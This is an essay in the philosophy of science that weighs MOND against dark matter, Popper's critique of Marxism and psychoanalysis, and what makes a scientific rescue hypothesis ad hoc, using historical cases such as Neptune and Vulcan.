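Even MOND needs some unseen matter in galaxy clusters. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters* (Combes, 2026) examines 106 clusters and finds that MOND requires 4 to 10 times less mass than Newton's law, but still more than astronomers can see. Combes suggests that the rest is ordinary matter, such as dead stars or small, dense clouds of cold gas. That could be true, since part of Zwicky's missing mass was ordinary gas, but astronomers would still have to find it. Relying on unseen matter also removes much of MOND's appeal, which was that it did without it.

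Milgrom's formula also doesn't describe how light bends or how the universe expands, so MOND's supporters have tried to build it into a relativistic theory. The best known, Jacob Bekenstein's TeVeS, implied that light and gravitational waves from the same distant event should generally arrive at different times. In 2017, light and gravitational waves from a collision of neutron stars 130 million light years away reached Earth less than two seconds apart. Duerr and Wolf count TeVeS as refuted. A newer theory, RMOND, agrees with the microwave background, but its inventors designed it to do so.

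Supporters of dark matter have had to retreat too, because experiments have not found their favourite candidate, the WIMP, a heavy particle that would occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. Many physicists expected WIMPs to exist because of supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a partner. *Dark Matter* (Cirelli, Strumia and Zupan, 2024) reports that the Large Hadron Collider has found no sign of supersymmetry and that searches have excluded much of the range in which WIMPs could exist. In December 2025 the team running the LZ experiment, which detects flashes in a tank of liquid xenon, reported no dark matter signal in 417 days of data. The detector, in the South Dakota mine where Davis counted solar neutrinos, is now sensitive enough to pick up the Sun's boron-8 neutrinos.

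These failed searches count heavily against WIMPs but only slightly against dark matter in general. Bethe and Peierls could calculate from measured half-lives how rarely a neutrino should react, so later experimenters knew how sensitive their detectors had to be. No measurement fixes how often dark matter reacts, so after each failed search its supporters can propose a particle that reacts less often. If dark matter acts only through gravity, no detector of this kind will ever find it.

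The other rescue concerns small galaxies. Simulations with dark matter alone produce more and denser satellite galaxies around the Milky Way than observers had found. Modellers answer that exploding stars blow gas out of small galaxies, which they call feedback. Astronomers can see these outflows, but modellers can adjust the strength of feedback in a simulation. Duerr and Wolf concede that some assumptions about how dark matter is distributed may serve mainly to protect the theory, but they think the physics of galaxies is too messy for these problems to count as refutations.

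Early galaxies have given MOND's supporters another argument. In 1998 Robert Sanders calculated that large galaxies would form much sooner under MOND than in the standard theory. The James Webb Space Telescope has since found more bright early galaxies than expected. In 2025 Rohan Naidu and colleagues reported one from about 280 million years after the big bang, and estimated that such galaxies were over a hundred times more common than earlier models had implied. But a galaxy's brightness is a measure of how fast it is forming stars rather than of its mass, and modellers can get brighter galaxies from the same dark matter by making star formation more efficient. Sanders deserves credit for the prediction, though he had no complete MOND cosmology to base it on.

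### Pairs of stars

The most direct recent test uses wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other thousands of AU apart. If two stars with a combined mass of 1.4 solar masses are 10,000 AU apart, their acceleration is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, which is below a₀. So small a space contains too little dark matter to affect them, so under Newton's law they should move at about 350 metres per second relative to each other if the orbit is circular. MOND strengthens the gravity between them, though the pull of the rest of the Galaxy weakens this effect. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) explains that gravity between the stars should still be up to 1.4 times as strong as Newton's law implies. That would raise their relative speed by a factor of up to √1.4, or 18 per cent, to about 415 metres per second.

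Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same catalogue, which is based on data from the European satellite Gaia. Some report a boost to gravity at about five standard deviations, while one group prefers Newton's law at nineteen. They disagree partly because many apparent pairs include a hidden third star, whose pull makes a visible star move faster, as stronger gravity would. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) applies strict rules for discarding doubtful pairs and finds Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, reply that one of these rules discards good measurements and so lowers the typical speed of the widest pairs. With eight times as many pairs in the low-acceleration range, they find a boost at more than three standard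 deviations.

Two analyses of the same 36 wide pairs of stars gave different results for the strength of gravity, largely because they used different methods to estimate the stars' true separations. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample* (2026) reports that gravity is about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law predicts, although two of the pairs account for most of the effect. Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, got 1.00, with a 68 per cent range of 0.81 to 1.24. Observers can accurately measure how far apart two stars are across the sky, but not how much farther away one is than the other. Saad and Ting treated the size of each orbit as an unknown and assumed that sizes vary as they do among other wide binaries. When they instead calculated each true separation directly from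 the apparent one and the orbit's orientation, as the earlier analysis had, they got 1.56.

For a boost of 1.4 against no boost, calculating the separation directly gives a rough Bayes factor of about 400 in favour of MOND. Saad and Ting's method, which treats the orbit's size as unknown, gives about 3.5 in favour of Newton, so even by that method these 36 pairs are only mild evidence against MOND. Chae, Park and Yoon (2026), in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, dispute the Newtonian result, using a method that also treats the orbit's size as unknown. In the same month, *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems* (2026) reported no anomaly in a larger sample.

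### Which side is degenerating?

The astrophysicist David Merritt argued in a 2020 book that, by Lakatos's criterion, MOND is progressive and we should prefer it to the standard theory. According to the *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics, Merritt credits the early versions of MOND with many novel predictions and the latest ones with fewer. Beyne and Marinoni quote his complaint that cosmologists added dark matter "purely in response to unanticipated observational facts". Lazutkina (2017), in *Theoretical terms and theoretical objects of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artefacts*, goes further, saying that dark matter theories make no unique predictions, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the third peak of the microwave background.

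Duerr and Wolf have three objections to Merritt. First, the various MOND theories share little beyond Milgrom's formula, so it is unclear what their hard core is. Second, researchers get no guidance from the formula on how to build the next theory, and have proceeded by trial and error. Third, as Merritt admits, the relativistic versions have made no new predictions that observers later confirmed. Duerr and Wolf add that Lakatos meant his standard for judging past science, often decades later, and did not use it to tell scientists which programme to join.

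Duerr and Wolf's last objection to Merritt is the strongest. The first is less convincing, because a₀ and the rule for weak gravity were definite enough to yield the galaxy predictions that they themselves praise. By Lakatos's definitions, MOND has been progressive for galaxies and degenerating for cosmology, while dark matter has been nearly the reverse. Lakatos gave no rule for weighing progress in one field against degeneration in another. Each side calls the other's hypothesis ad hoc. Duerr and Wolf try to settle this by asking which hypothesis fits better with the rest of physics, and they choose dark matter, partly because Milgrom's original formula violates the conservation of energy.

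Galaxy clusters seem a better reason to prefer unseen matter. MOND needs unseen matter there as well as a new law, whereas the standard theory needs only the unseen matter. However, the standard theory still lacks a fully satisfactory explanation of why unseen matter follows visible matter so closely in galaxies.

### What would settle it

Detecting a dark matter particle would do most to settle the question, especially if different kinds of detector measured the same properties and the particle was common enough to account for the Galaxy's missing mass. Milgrom's formula would then be a useful summary of how galaxies form rather than a law of gravity.

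Wide binaries could settle the question in favour of a changed law of gravity, since dark matter cannot make them move faster. CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency released Gaia's fourth catalogue on 2 December 2026, with 66 months of observations, nearly twice as many as the third. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* fixed its test before the release, so nobody can adjust it to get a preferred answer. If both camps find speeds 18 per cent higher than Newton's law predicts, that law fails for weak gravity, although clusters would still seem to contain unseen matter. If they agree that the speeds are no higher than predicted, MOND's supporters could still assume that the law changes more abruptly around a₀, or that the Galaxy's pull suppresses the effect more than they had calculated. They would have much less freedom to adjust their theory than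 the defenders of dark matter have after a failed search, because the law must still fit the rotation of galaxies, and radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn already limits how it can change.

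## Were Marxism and psychoanalysis protected from refutation?

Supporters of dark matter and of MOND accuse each other of ad hoc changes, but both can name observations that would count against their own theories. In Vienna in 1919, the young Karl Popper came to think that the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler could name no such observations. Sigmund Freud had founded psychoanalysis, which traces neuroses and much ordinary behaviour to unconscious wishes, many of them sexual. Alfred Adler had broken with Freud and made feelings of inferiority central instead. Popper was briefly a Marxist that year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and he worked with children in Adler's clinics.

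### Popper's two complaints

In the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he easily explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

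Popper's first complaint was that psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has redirected his impulses into something noble. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. By contrast, the eclipse observers of 1919 would have refuted Einstein's theory of gravity if they had found that starlight does not bend near the Sun.

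Under Bayes' rule, a case that is equally probable whether or not Adler is right has a Bayes factor of 1, and the combined factor for a thousand and one such cases is still 1. But Popper showed only that both theories could explain both men, which is a weaker claim. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain can explain a dry day, but the dry day still counts against her. Adler's problem was that he gave no such probabilities in advance.

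Popper's second complaint, about Marxism, was different. He granted that Marx had made testable predictions, for example about the social revolution, and said that events had refuted them. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. In his view, this made Marxism untestable, which psychoanalysis had been from the start. He did not conclude that Freud and Adler were wrong, and he thought much of what they said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology.

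### Immunizing stratagems

Popper called a rescue of this kind a "conventionalist stratagem". He later adopted the German philosopher Hans Albert's term, "immunizing stratagem", for a way of changing or interpreting a theory so that no observation could count against it.

The simplest way to protect a theory from refutation is to state it in vague terms. Marx wrote in *Capital* that as capital accumulates, the worker's situation must grow worse, "be his payment high or low". Rising wages refute this claim if "worse" means lower wages, but not necessarily if it means a smaller share of what the economy produces. Suppose wages rise from 100 to 150 while profits rise from 100 to 300. Workers can buy 50% more, but their share has fallen from a half to a third. Each reading can be tested by itself, so the claim becomes immune only when its defenders switch between them to fit the latest figures.

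Defenders can also protect a theory by using it to explain why critics reject it. Popper recalled that Marxists attributed disbelief to class interest, and Freudians to unanalysed repressions. An analyst could likewise treat a patient's rejection of an interpretation as resistance to a painful truth. Freud replied in 1937 that he gave a patient's plain "yes" as little weight as a plain "no", and looked instead for new memories that fitted the interpretation. That is a better test, provided the analyst has not prompted the memories.

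Defenders can also change the claim after the event. This tactic is the hardest to judge, because Le Verrier changed an assumption after the event too. The change is harmless if the new claim can itself be refuted.

Bamford thinks the notion of "avoiding" a refutation is incoherent, partly because Popper confuses a sentence with the claim it expresses. This is a useful correction. If Marxists give the sentence "workers will grow poorer" a new meaning, they are making a different claim in the same words. Their original claim is still false, so the new meaning does not protect it.

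### What Marx's followers predicted

Marx argued that competition forces capitalists to install ever more machinery. He predicted that profits would fall, small firms would fail, and a growing mass of degraded workers would unite and take power. Lakatos thought Marxism had wrongly predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. In his account, Marxists explained every failure, but only afterwards. They attributed rising living standards to imperialism and found reasons why the revolution had come in backward Russia. He therefore treated Marxism as a model case of a degenerating programme.

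Lakatos had a personal stake in this verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he helped build the Stalinist state in Hungary before it imprisoned him, and he later wanted a standard that would place Soviet Marxism outside science. He may have been right about Soviet Marxism, but that verdict gives little support to a standard he designed to produce it.

The sociologist Michael Burawoy replied to Lakatos in a 1990 essay, "Marxism as Science", translated into Portuguese as *Marxismo como Ciência* (Burawoy, 2025). He accepts Lakatos's standard but calls his history inaccurate. He takes the hard core of Marxism to be seven postulates from a preface Marx wrote in 1859, one of which is that class struggle drives the change from one economic system to the next. He then divides the later tradition into branches and judges each separately.

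| Writer | What the writer expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leon Trotsky, 1906 | Russian workers would lead a revolution against the tsar and carry it on to socialism, and it would spread west | They took power in 1917, but the revolution did not spread |
| Rosa Luxemburg, 1913 and 1918 | Rivalry for colonies would lead to war; without free institutions, Soviet rule would become rule by bureaucrats | War came in 1914, and the bureaucrats took over |
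| Vladimir Lenin, 1916 | Colonies would fight for independence, and wars between capitalist powers were inevitable | Many colonies did; the leading capitalist powers have not fought each other since 1945 |
| Karl Kautsky, from 1891 | Capitalism would give way once it had matured, at no stated date | Nothing to check |

Burawoy counts the first three as progressive, along with the Italian Antonio Gramsci, who explained why revolution had failed in the West. He counts Kautsky and official Soviet Marxism as degenerating.

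Trotsky's forecast of the Russian revolution disproves Lakatos's claim that Marxists explained it only after the event. Eleven years before the 1917 revolution, Trotsky argued that Russia had a weak middle class and a militant working class because it had acquired modern factories late and with foreign money, although he could already draw on the failed revolution of 1905. Burawoy also quotes Trotsky's 1936 warning that if the Soviet bureaucracy fell and no new socialist power replaced it, capitalism would return and industry and culture would decline catastrophically. The Soviet Union broke up a year after Burawoy's essay appeared, and Russia's output fell by roughly 40 per cent during the 1990s.

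These successes support Trotsky much more than they support the core of Marxism. Georgi Plekhanov, the leading Russian Marxist of the time, started from the same core and concluded that Russia must first go through a long capitalist stage. When two followers derive opposite forecasts from one core, the forecast that comes true is only weak evidence for the core. Dividing the tradition into branches weakens the evidence further, because with enough branches some are likely to succeed by chance. In 1899 Eduard Bernstein argued that capitalism was becoming more stable and that workers could improve their conditions through elections and unions. This was the best forecast anyone in the movement made about Western Europe, but Bernstein had to give up parts of the core to make it, so Burawoy credits it to a new programme.

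Lenin's account of imperialism shows how mixed the record is. He argued that capitalists earned extra profits by investing in poorer countries and used some of the money to buy off the better-paid workers at home. This explained two anomalies, rising wages and the support that socialist parties gave to their own governments in 1914. The account had further consequences, so it was not ad hoc in the sense used here. One consequence is that workers in the imperial countries should have suffered when the colonies became independent. But Britain, France and the Netherlands lost nearly all their colonies in the thirty years after 1945, and their workers' wages rose faster than ever. Burawoy answers that once capitalism has taken root everywhere, capitalists can collect their profits without governing the colonies. That may be true, but it is another change made after the event. In *Marxism without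 micro-foundations*, Burawoy (1995) himself names the durability of capitalism and the passivity of its working class as the two anomalies confronting Marxism.

### Could anyone have refuted Freud?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that Popper had misjudged psychoanalysis. In Simply Charly's interview *Testing Freud* (2010), he calls Freud's theory "demonstrably falsifiable". This matters to Popper's wider argument because, as Grünbaum observes in *The degeneration of Popper's theory of demarcation* (1989), Popper used psychoanalysis as his main example to show that his own standard of what counts as science was superior.

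One of Grünbaum's examples is a case that Freud published in 1915. Freud held that paranoia results from repressed homosexual love, so the imagined persecutor should be of the patient's own sex. A lawyer brought him a woman who believed that a male colleague had arranged for someone to photograph the two of them together. Freud wrote that either the theory was wrong or the woman was not paranoid and her story was true. So he knew what kind of case would contradict his theory. Grünbaum derived another test from the theory, which is that paranoia should become rarer if the taboo on homosexuality weakens, because fewer people should repress such wishes.

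But Freud kept the theory. He asked to see the woman again, and she mentioned that she had earlier watched the man talking to her elderly supervisor, who reminded her of her mother. Freud concluded that the original persecutor was the supervisor, standing in for the mother. He was entitled to ask for more of the story, but he went on looking because the first version contradicted his theory, and he stopped when he had one that did not. A search like this tends to end in agreement with the theory whether or not it is true.

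The seduction theory is a better example for Grünbaum, because it was testable and Freud did abandon it, on the basis of a sound argument from evidence. In 1896 he claimed that hysteria, a diagnosis then given for symptoms such as unexplained paralysis, always originated in sexual abuse in early childhood. The next year he told his friend Wilhelm Fliess that he no longer believed it, because his treatments were not succeeding and abuse would have to be implausibly common. If only one abused child in ten became hysterical, for instance, there would have to be ten times as many victims of abuse as hysterics.

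Freud's next theory was harder to test. He came to treat many of the stories of abuse as fantasies that expressed the child's own wishes. A relative's testimony could in principle show that a particular assault never happened, but could hardly show that a child had never wished for something. The change therefore failed Popper's rule that an auxiliary hypothesis must make a theory more testable.

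### Evidence from the couch

Grünbaum thought Freud's theory was testable but poorly supported, because nearly all the evidence came from patients in treatment. An analyst who expects to hear about childhood wishes may convey this through questions, hints and signs of interest, and patients may then report such wishes. Popper had raised the same worry in a footnote. He quoted Freud's concession that analysts might have suggested most of the dreams they used, and Freud's surprising remark that this did not make the results less reliable.

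Bayes' rule shows how much an analyst's suggestions can weaken the evidence from patients who accept an interpretation. Suppose patients accept a correct interpretation 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Each acceptance then has a Bayes factor of 4, and ten independent patients who accept the same kind of interpretation multiply the odds that it is correct by about a million. If the analyst's hints lead patients to accept wrong interpretations 70 per cent of the time, the factor for each falls to 1.14, and ten patients multiply the odds by less than four. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a large number of cases does not solve the problem.

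Freud had an answer, which Grünbaum reconstructed and named the tally argument. Freud held that a patient recovers only if the interpretations "tally" with what is really in the patient's mind. If so, lasting cures would show that the interpretations were true and not merely suggested. The argument is valid, but it needs the premise that only true insight cures a neurosis. Some neurotic patients recover without treatment, and others recover under therapists who reject Freud's ideas. Grünbaum concluded that psychoanalysts need evidence from outside the consulting room, and in 2010 he called the evidence they had found there "rather sparse".

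### Cioffi's defence of the charge

The philosopher Frank Cioffi agreed with Grünbaum that Popper's standard was the wrong one but still called Freud a pseudoscientist. In *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?*, an essay extract on Butterflies and Wheels, he points out that newspaper astrology is testable too, so being testable doesn't show that a theory is scientific. He argues that Freud's changes of mind don't show this either, unless new observations prompted them. Cioffi also denies that holding on to a theory against the evidence makes someone a pseudoscientist, since scientists have often done that and turned out to be right.

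According to Cioffi, the fault lies in claiming to have tested a theory without having done so. Freud wrote that he "never" found a neurosis without a sexual cause, but he never made clear what would have counted as finding one. Cioffi reads the Adler story in the same way. Adler was free to explain away an awkward case, but he was wrong to then count it as further confirmation.

In an interview with Simply Charly, Cioffi compares this with a story about J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. Before his agents tapped a suspect's telephone, Hoover supposedly prepared two verdicts: "subversive" if they heard something incriminating, and "cunning subversive" if they did not. Cioffi objects that Hoover needed a third category, "yet to be decided". Hearing nothing incriminating should even have counted slightly in the suspect's favour. If 40 per cent of subversives give themselves away and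 innocent people never do, the probability of hearing nothing incriminating is 0.6 for a subversive and 1 for an innocent person. If half the suspects are subversives, hearing nothing incriminating therefore lowers the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 3:5.

Grünbaum answered that he had never thought testability was enough to make a theory scientific. The claim that the Moon is made of green cheese is testable, but it is not part of science. He avoided the word "pseudoscience" because nobody has drawn the boundary clearly, and asked only whether the evidence supports the theory. He thought Freud's honesty had no bearing on that question. Cioffi replied that people need some reason to examine a theory, and that in Freud's case the reason was trust in his reports. He quoted Robert Holt, an admirer of Freud, as admitting that Freud made up many of his reconstructions and later presented them as things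 his patients had told him.

Grünbaum is right that a dishonest author can arrive at a true theory, but Cioffi has the stronger argument about the evidence. Only Freud and the patient were in the room, so a case history is only as reliable as Freud's reporting. Psychoanalysts still reject the charge of dishonesty. Meyersohn calls it a myth in *Revisiting Freud’s “Discrediting”*, written after the death of Freud's critic Frederick Crews.

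### The theory or its defenders?

Popper blamed Freud's theory itself, but for Marxism he blamed the followers. Cioffi blames conduct in both of his examples. In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) presents a distinction he worked out with Johan Braeckman that covers both kinds of fault. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to shield a belief system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a part of the system that shields it.

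Resistance is a defence mechanism in this sense, because anyone who accepts Freud's account of repression already has a reason to expect that people will reject it. Freud's unconscious forces are another. He admitted in 1920 that analysts cannot tell in advance which of two forces will prove stronger, and can only conclude afterwards that the one that prevailed must have been the stronger. The same theory can therefore fit both the man who drowns the child and the man who tries to save it. *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience* also locates the trouble in psychoanalysis itself. It argues that some sociologists are wrong to claim that scientists in general construct the facts they report, but that the claim fairly describes Freudian analysis.

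The Marxist prediction that poverty would grow could be refuted until people changed its meaning. But Marx's theory also had a built-in defence, because it traced people's opinions to their class, so believers could attribute any criticism to the critic's class. Trotsky and Luxemburg held the same theory and still made forecasts that could fail.

A defence mechanism therefore makes bad practice easy but not inevitable. Popper asked analysts to agree beforehand which observations would refute their claims, and nothing in Freud's theory prevents this. An analyst could write down what an interpretation implies about a patient's childhood, and someone who has not seen the interpretation could then question the family. The idea of resistance may be true, since people do sometimes reject painful facts about themselves. If so, a patient's "no" is weak evidence against an interpretation, but it is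 not evidence for it.

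## Which features set the successful rescues apart, and could they be seen at the time?

Naming a test in advance can't be the only thing that separates a good rescue from a bad one. Popper asked psychoanalysts to agree beforehand on what would refute their theory. Le Verrier did roughly that for his proposed planet Vulcan by announcing when it should next cross the Sun, yet Vulcan does not exist. The table compares nineteen rescues. The years run from the proposal until most specialists considered the question settled, and some of those dates are a matter of judgement.

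| What scientists changed | Independent test | Result | More than one problem? | Freedom left | Outcome, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planets (Neptune) | A planet near 325° | Found within 1° | No | Mass against distance | Right, under 1 |
| What beta decay emits (neutrino) | Sharp limit to electron energies; later, reactions near a reactor | Both found | Yes, energy and spin | Mass, magnetism | Right, 26 |
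| Whether neutrinos change type | More neutrinos in total than electron neutrinos | About three times as many | Not at first | Two numbers | Right, 33 |
| Whether an element's atoms all weigh the same (isotopes) | Lead from different ores differs in weight | It does | Yes, fractional weights and inseparable radioactive substances | Share of each isotope | Right, 33 |
| Cosmological constant (1984) | Rate of expansion, flatness of space | Both fit 0.7 | Yes, missing density and ages of stars | One number | Right so far, 16 |
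| Number of planets (Vulcan) | Transits, sightings at eclipses | None confirmed | No | Mass against distance, one body or many | Wrong, 49 |
| Dust near the Sun | Tilt of the Earth's orbit, motion of the Moon | Inconclusive | Yes, four planets | Five numbers | Wrong, 12 |
| Number of planets (Planet X) | A planet near a predicted place | Pluto, 6° away and far too light | No | Mass and position | Wrong, 78 |
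| Temperature of the Sun's core | Largest shortfall in boron-8 neutrinos | The reverse | No | One number | Wrong, 34 |
| Accuracy of chlorine's atomic weight | Purer samples closer to a whole number | No closer | Yes, every misfit | Any sample might be impure | Wrong, 45 |
| Size of Prout's unit | Better measurements closer to halves or quarters | No closer | Yes, several elements | Ever smaller units | Wrong, 17 |
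| What phlogiston is (hydrogen) | The gas turns a calx into metal | It does | Yes, smelting and the gas from metals | Little | Wrong, 9 |
| Weight of phlogiston (negative) | None | None | No | Any weight | Wrong, about 40 |
| Order of the planets (Tycho) | Full phases of Venus, not named by Tycho | Seen | Yes | Little | Wrong, about 100 |
| Cosmological constant (1917) | Motions of stars | No usable result | No | None | Wrong, 14 |
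| Source of the microwaves (starlight and dust) | Shape of the spectrum | Very hard to match | Yes, the energy from making helium | Shape and amount of grains | Wrong, about 20 |
| Why wages rose (imperialism) | Workers lose when the colonies go | Wages rose faster | Yes, wages and the votes of 1914 | A lot | Disputed |
| Source of patients' stories (fantasies) | None | None | No | Almost unlimited | Never tested |
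| Amount of matter (dark matter) | Bending of light, pattern in the microwaves | Both found | Yes | Kind of particle | Open, 93 |

### Testing the features

All five rescues that proved right had a named test, but so did nine of the eleven that proved wrong. A named test lets people check a rescue, but having one is only weak evidence that the rescue will prove right.

Passing the test is a much better sign, though three of the failed hypotheses also passed one. Priestley's hydrogen turned a calx into metal, but the calx losing oxygen also explains that. Pluto lay near a predicted position, which chance could explain, and Venus shows the phases that Tycho's system implies, but Copernicus's system implies them too. So passing a test supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the result would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false. A second measurement also helps. Neptune's mass,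 calculated from Triton's orbit, was roughly what its effect on Uranus required, whereas Pluto has about a three-thousandth of the mass Lowell predicted. Astronomers could see these differences without knowing how later physics would turn out, but they had to wait for the measurements.

Before any test, the most useful question seems to be whether people should already have noticed the proposed thing if it existed. By 1860, people should have noticed Vulcan, and this counted heavily against it. The same objection did not apply to Neptune, or to the neutrino once Bethe and Peierls had calculated how rarely it reacts.

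The same check misled Maxwell about hydrogen, because he had no idea how rare the heavy kind is. It also counted against Copernicus, who had to suppose that the stars were enormously far away because nobody could see their yearly shift. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, points out that this supposition conflicted with what astronomers then accepted, and counts it as ad hoc. Copernicus was right about the distance, but telescopes could not show the shift until the nineteenth century. So the check can count heavily against a rescue when someone has worked out how visible the thing should be, but only slightly when they are guessing.

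The number of separate facts a hypothesis fits matters only to the extent that it exceeds the number of values left adjustable. The later cosmological constant does well by this measure because it fits three measurements with two unknowns. Solving several problems at once is a weaker sign of success. The Neptune hypothesis succeeded but solved only one problem. Seeliger's dust accounted for the motions of four planets, but he had five numbers to adjust. Pauli was right about the neutrino but wrong to think that it explained the nitrogen nucleus.

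Having little to adjust does not make a rescue more likely to succeed, but it does make a success more convincing and a failure harder to explain away. Einstein's constant of 1917 had nothing to adjust, since the density of matter fixed its value, and it failed. The hypothesis that neutrinos change type had two unknown numbers and was right.

How long a rescue remained unsettled doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. The median time to a settlement was 26 years for the rescues that proved right and 34 for those that proved wrong, but there are too few cases for that difference to be meaningful. Prout's rule looked refuted for half a century until a discovery in another field revived it.

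The remaining feature is the reason for the proposal. Einstein introduced the cosmological constant because he wanted a static universe, and Prout had adjusted chlorine's density to get a whole number. Philosophers call it epistemic luck when someone holds a true belief without adequate reasons. In the volume edited by Frigg and colleagues, Crupi says that most scholarship on the early Copernicans has come to treat them as lucky in this way, though he disagrees. The term fits Prout rather well. It doesn't fit Einstein, because his belief about what the constant did was false, so the table gives the constant two rows.

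### How long may scientists persist?

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover but never said how long its supporters could wait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If scientists must leave a degenerating programme, they will sometimes leave one that was about to recover. If they may stay as long as they like, the standard rules nothing out, which Feyerabend saw as little different from "anything goes".

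Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He said people may stay with a degenerating programme if they honestly and publicly admit which of their predictions failed and where they have made none. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Lakatos promised a crushing answer, but he died in 1974, and his surviving letters contain threats but no argument. The encyclopedia still calls the matter an open problem.

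Lakatos's school soon supplied an awkward example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The encyclopedia describes this as a spectacular vindication of the environmental programme, which is a little strong, since a rise between generations does not settle what causes any other difference. But Flynn's finding certainly revived the programme.

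A fixed time limit would work badly for the cases in the table. A thirty-year limit would have ruled out two of the five rescues that proved right (isotopes and neutrinos that change type), while five of the eleven wrong ones did not last long enough for the limit to apply.

Part of the answer to Feyerabend may be to count failed tests instead of years, lowering a hypothesis's odds after each failed search, as with Planet Nine. By that count, the neutrino's odds barely fell in two decades without a detection, while Vulcan's fell after each failed search during a clear eclipse. The remaining odds can help a scientist or funder decide whether the next search is worth its cost, given the value of success. Two people with different costs might reasonably choose differently without overstating the hypothesis's record.

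The method requires estimating how likely each search was to succeed. Nobody can do that for dark matter particles in general, so Feyerabend's objection still largely applies to them.

### Is "ad hoc" a useful label?

In 1966 the philosopher Carl Hempel warned that it is easy to dismiss past suggestions as ad hoc with hindsight, but much harder to judge a new one. Beyne and Marinoni, who quote him, add that people now call Neptune a great prediction and Vulcan an ad hoc hypothesis, although the two had the same standing when Le Verrier proposed them. This is right about the proposals themselves, but it overlooks how soon their standing differed. Within months of the Vulcan proposal, astronomers had good reasons to doubt it that did not depend on Einstein's theory.

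Scott considers neither planet hypothesis ad hoc, but she does apply the label to a change in the theory of continental drift. Alfred Wegener had proposed that gravitational forces push the continents through the ocean floor, and critics showed that the forces were far too weak. Alexander du Toit answered that radioactive heat melts the floor at the continents' edges. His mechanism was wrong, but the continents do move. So by her definition, one of the planet hypotheses failed along with its core theory even though it was not ad hoc, while du Toit's ad hoc change protected a core claim that survived.

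Jarrett Leplin gave the most elaborate definition in 1975. By his account, a hypothesis H that scientists add to a theory T because of a result E is ad hoc only if it meets five conditions:

1. E is an anomaly for T alone but not for T with H added.
2. E is evidence for H, but no other result supports H, H has no other use within T's domain, and no other theory supports it.
3. There are not sufficient grounds for holding H true or for holding it false.
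4. H is consistent with accepted theory and with the essential claims of T.
5. T faces other problems, and there is good reason to think that they and E have a common source, so that nobody can solve any of them properly without replacing T by something deeper.

The fifth condition treats an ad hoc change as a patch over a deeper fault. In hindsight, that describes Mercury well. But in 1859 astronomers had no good reason to link Mercury's orbit with other problems in Newton's theory, so Leplin's definition would not have counted Vulcan as ad hoc, just as it did not count Neptune. Schindler objects that the condition also rules out every case in which a theory has only one anomaly. Beyne and Marinoni use the definition to defend Zwicky's dark matter, which they say fails the first two conditions.

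Christopher Hunt concluded in 2012 that scientists should drop the term "ad hoc". He argued that every hypothesis has some purpose, and that calling one ad hoc expresses little more than taste, which changes over time. Schindler replies that if this were so, nobody could object to any patch that made a theory fit the data. Disagreement about the label also doesn't prove that it is subjective, because some of the people who disagree may be mistaken.

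Schindler proposes that a rescue is ad hoc if neither the core theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. His example is Ptolemy, who had to line up the centres of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles with the Sun, although nothing in his theory explained the alignment.

He also argues that independent support does not settle whether a hypothesis is contrived. Someone who says that God put fossils in the rocks to test our faith could claim each new fossil as further support, but the idea would be just as contrived. His more serious example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain how elementary particles get their mass. Physicists had long complained that the mechanism had too many arbitrary features. In 2012 experimenters found the particle it predicted, but those features are as arbitrary as before.

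The Higgs example shows persuasively how physicists use the term "ad hoc", and why the term is a poor guide to truth. By Schindler's account, the Higgs mechanism, Planck's formula of 1900 and Copernicus's distant stars were all ad hoc, and all were partly right. He says Neptune was not ad hoc because Newton's theory, given the motion of Uranus, gave good reason to expect another planet. But the same reasoning, applied to the motion of Mercury, supported Vulcan, which does not exist.

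Beyne and Marinoni prefer to rank hypotheses on a scale rather than give them fixed labels. An ad hoc hypothesis, at the bottom, serves a single purpose. A coherent hypothesis connects with several theories or observations, and a cornerstone supports a whole field. A hypothesis can move up as scientists learn more, which fits the history better. But when they place the neutrino above the bottom, they cite reactions and properties that physicists established between 1956 and 1998. The scale is meant to record the connections a hypothesis has at a given time, but this ranking uses connections that the neutrino hypothesis acquired later.

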